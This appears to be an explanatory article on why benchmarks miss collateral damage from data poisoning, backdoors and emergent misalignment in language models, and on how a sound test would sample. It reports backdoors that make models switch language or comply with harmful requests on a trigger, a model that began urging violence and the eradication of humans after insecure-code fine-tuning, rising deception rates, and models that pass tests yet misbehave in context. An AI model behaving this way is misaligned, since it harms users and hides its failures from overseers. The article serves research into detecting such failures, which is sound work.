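| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 5,153 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 10,042 |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | 1,273 |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 500 |
| MedMCQA | Medical entrance exams | 4,183 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | Clinical questions | 272 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | Professional medical questions | 265 |

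These benchmarks could hardly have shown the damage. About 70% of the items test general language ability, and the medical exams cover so many subjects that few of their questions are likely to be about vaccines. If 1% of MedQA were, that would be 13 questions. A model that went from answering a third of them correctly to answering none correctly would lose about 0.3 points. Random variation between training runs could easily be larger. If exactly one of two clean models was right on each of a fifth of the questions, their scores would typically differ by about 1.25 points by chance.

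The format of the questions makes the exams even less sensitive. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Suppose a model completes a sentence about a vaccine correctly 93 times in 100 and harmfully the other seven. If its probabilities for the multiple-choice options were close to those rates, it would get full marks. In the test for harm, the researchers instead gave the model the start of a sentence, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "safety", and let it write the rest with some randomness.

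These prompts are ordinary openings that aren't designed to provoke a bad answer, so someone using the model normally could encounter the same harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that cites the study, nevertheless calls them adversarial.

False answers about vaccines are target damage, so unchanged benchmark scores are consistent with low collateral damage. But the study also found collateral damage that the benchmarks did not detect. In a larger experiment, the researchers wrote false articles about half of 60 medical topics. The Ars Technica report quotes them as finding that the poisoned models also produced more harmful text about the topics they had not attacked. A developer who saw only the benchmark scores would have wrongly concluded that the rest of the model's medical knowledge was intact.

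Checking the answers directly worked much better than using exams. Alber and colleagues built a program that extracts medical claims from a passage and looks for them in a database of known medical relationships. It flagged about 92% of harmful passages, and about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

### Prompts that resemble the trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the inputs nearest the target. Their main result is that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

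The backdoor in those models made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of each poisoned model's writing with and without the trigger. The comparison shows that the attack worked and that the gibberish depended on the trigger, but it can't show whether the model's ordinary writing was slightly worse than a clean model's, because both measurements come from the poisoned model.

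A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The researchers calculated three percentages:

- **Attack success rate:** how often the model switches language when the prompt contains the trigger.
- **Clean accuracy:** how often it does not switch when there is no trigger.
- **Near-trigger accuracy:** how often it does not switch when the prompt contains a phrase that looks like the trigger but differs from it.

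Clean accuracy here shows only that language switching did not spread to ordinary prompts. A model that wrote nothing but false statements in English would still score 100%.

A drop in near-trigger accuracy resembles damage to a neighbouring cluster. Phrases similar to the trigger hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so a model could switch language after all of them without visibly lowering clean accuracy. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on up to ten batches of entirely poisoned text. Clean accuracy didn't change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. The model had apparently learned to respond to similar phrases as well as the trigger.

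This damage was temporary. When the researchers continued training on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the backdoor faded only slowly. The amount of collateral damage a test finds can therefore depend on when it is run. The researchers point out that an attacker benefits from poisoning the data early, because later training makes the backdoor more precise and harder to detect.

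The benchmarks could also have missed similar short-lived damage, because the researchers ran them after the model had trained on five poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones. Across eight benchmarks, its scores differed from the clean model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points, averaging −0.04. The largest drop was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where the score fell from 23% to 22%. That drop is smaller than the 1.5-point gap between the researchers' own score for the clean model and the published one.

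LogiQA couldn't have shown much damage. Its questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the clean model was already below that. The other benchmarks are more informative, since the model scored 69% on LAMBADA and 91% on a set of science questions. Those results are good evidence that the attack did little lasting harm to the abilities these benchmarks test, but they don't measure the tone, honesty or safety of the model's answers.

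The researchers also fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For this model, clean and near-trigger accuracy measured how often it still refused such requests without the exact trigger. Both stayed high, so the extra compliance was mostly limited to prompts with the exact trigger. This is a more useful test for a chat model because it measures behaviour that matters to its users.

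### When narrow training changes unrelated answers

Side effects can spread far beyond similar phrases. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included suggestions to use violence to make quick money and calls to eradicate humans. Researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, with incorrect advice and even with some harmless-looking data.

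The researchers chose the training data openly to study how a model generalises, not to carry out a poisoning attack. In the original experiment, the insecure code made up the whole fine-tuning set. A poisoner would usually control a much smaller share, so the side effects might be weaker. But the results show that training on one task can change a model's answers on many others, and a test of coding ability wouldn't reveal those changes.

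*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark for measuring these changes. It has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, making 104 combinations.

The researchers first removed test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. If they had trained a model on insecure code, for example, they didn't count its answers to requests for malware. In a poisoning study, the filter function does this. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) illustrates why the step is necessary. When a model trained on risky financial advice gives bad advice about making money quickly, it is doing what it learned to do, so the answer isn't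 a side effect.

For each behaviour, Domingues and colleagues calculated

shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 75% gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100%. The table shows each model's average over the 13 datasets. The last two columns are changes in percentage points. The capability score combines tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

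| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Capability score | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
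| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Capability scores rose slightly in five of the eight models, and four of those five also became considerably more deceptive. A developer who checked only capability would have seen nothing wrong with them. The scores also did not reflect a loss of coherence in Qwen3-8B, whose share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points while its capability score rose by a point.

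Between 46% and 70% of answers on the deception items were already deceptive before fine-tuning, so the rate had little room to rise. For Gemma-4-31B, a shift of 0.425 is a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points, which is still large. Deception accounts for about 70% of that model's total shift, so its low average of 0.079 combines one large change with seven small ones.

Earlier studies usually reported a single rate of misaligned answers to a short list of questions. Domingues and colleagues tested their 104 fine-tuned models on the original eight questions. Among pairs of models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what sampling error would produce. The models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. The harm also varied across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues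 (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe it as broad but uneven. They could predict some of this variation from a model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning, so it may be possible to identify vulnerable questions in advance.

These shifts are differences between each model before and after fine-tuning, not differences from a clean model trained by the same procedure. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained such a clean model on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no shift, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused most of the change. But they used one random seed for each combination, so the smaller differences between models could be retraining noise.

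### What a sound test would sample

A sound test would compare several clean and several poisoned models on at least four kinds of prompt.

| Prompts | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Questions on the attacker's topic, or with the trigger | Whether the attack works |
| Questions on neighbouring topics, or with similar phrases | Whether the damage spreads to the nearest inputs |
| Ordinary requests in many subjects and languages, from different groups of users | Whether some people get worse answers than before |
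| Open-ended questions unrelated to the attack | Whether the model's general behaviour has changed |

The researcher should collect several answers to each prompt and score them for several behaviours and for accuracy, coherence and refusals. Refusals matter because a model that stops answering legitimate questions is less useful, even if it never says anything false. The researcher should report the result for the most damaged combination of topic and behaviour as well as the average.

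Checking for collateral damage in every combination of topic, language and user group soon requires a lot of scoring. Twenty topics, ten languages and five user groups make 1,000 combinations. With 100 answers for each, the researcher has to score 100,000 answers per model, or 600,000 for three clean and three poisoned models. Even then, if the rate of harmful answers in one combination were 5% in a single clean model and 10% in a single poisoned model, the difference could easily be due to chance. EMERGE reports results by behaviour and training dataset, but not by language or user group.

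With so many answers to score, researchers usually have to use another language model as the judge, and it can make mistakes. Domingues and colleagues used two such judges from different companies and averaged their results. But only one person checked the judges' accuracy, so an error that all three made would go unnoticed.

Rare harm is difficult to rule out. Even if none of 3,000 randomly chosen answers is harmful, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%, which is 1,000 harmful answers a day for a service that answers a million questions a day. Tests with one question and one answer also provide little evidence about how a model behaves in long conversations or when it can use other software.

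A sample of ordinary prompts will also miss a backdoor's trigger, and emergent misalignment can similarly depend on context. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which attempts to remove this misalignment produced models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

An attacker's trigger may be something the researcher wouldn't think of as one. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could target people from one socio-economic group through sentence structures that their prompts share. If the researcher writes every test prompt in the same educated English, the test could miss both the harm to that group and any collateral damage to people who write similarly.
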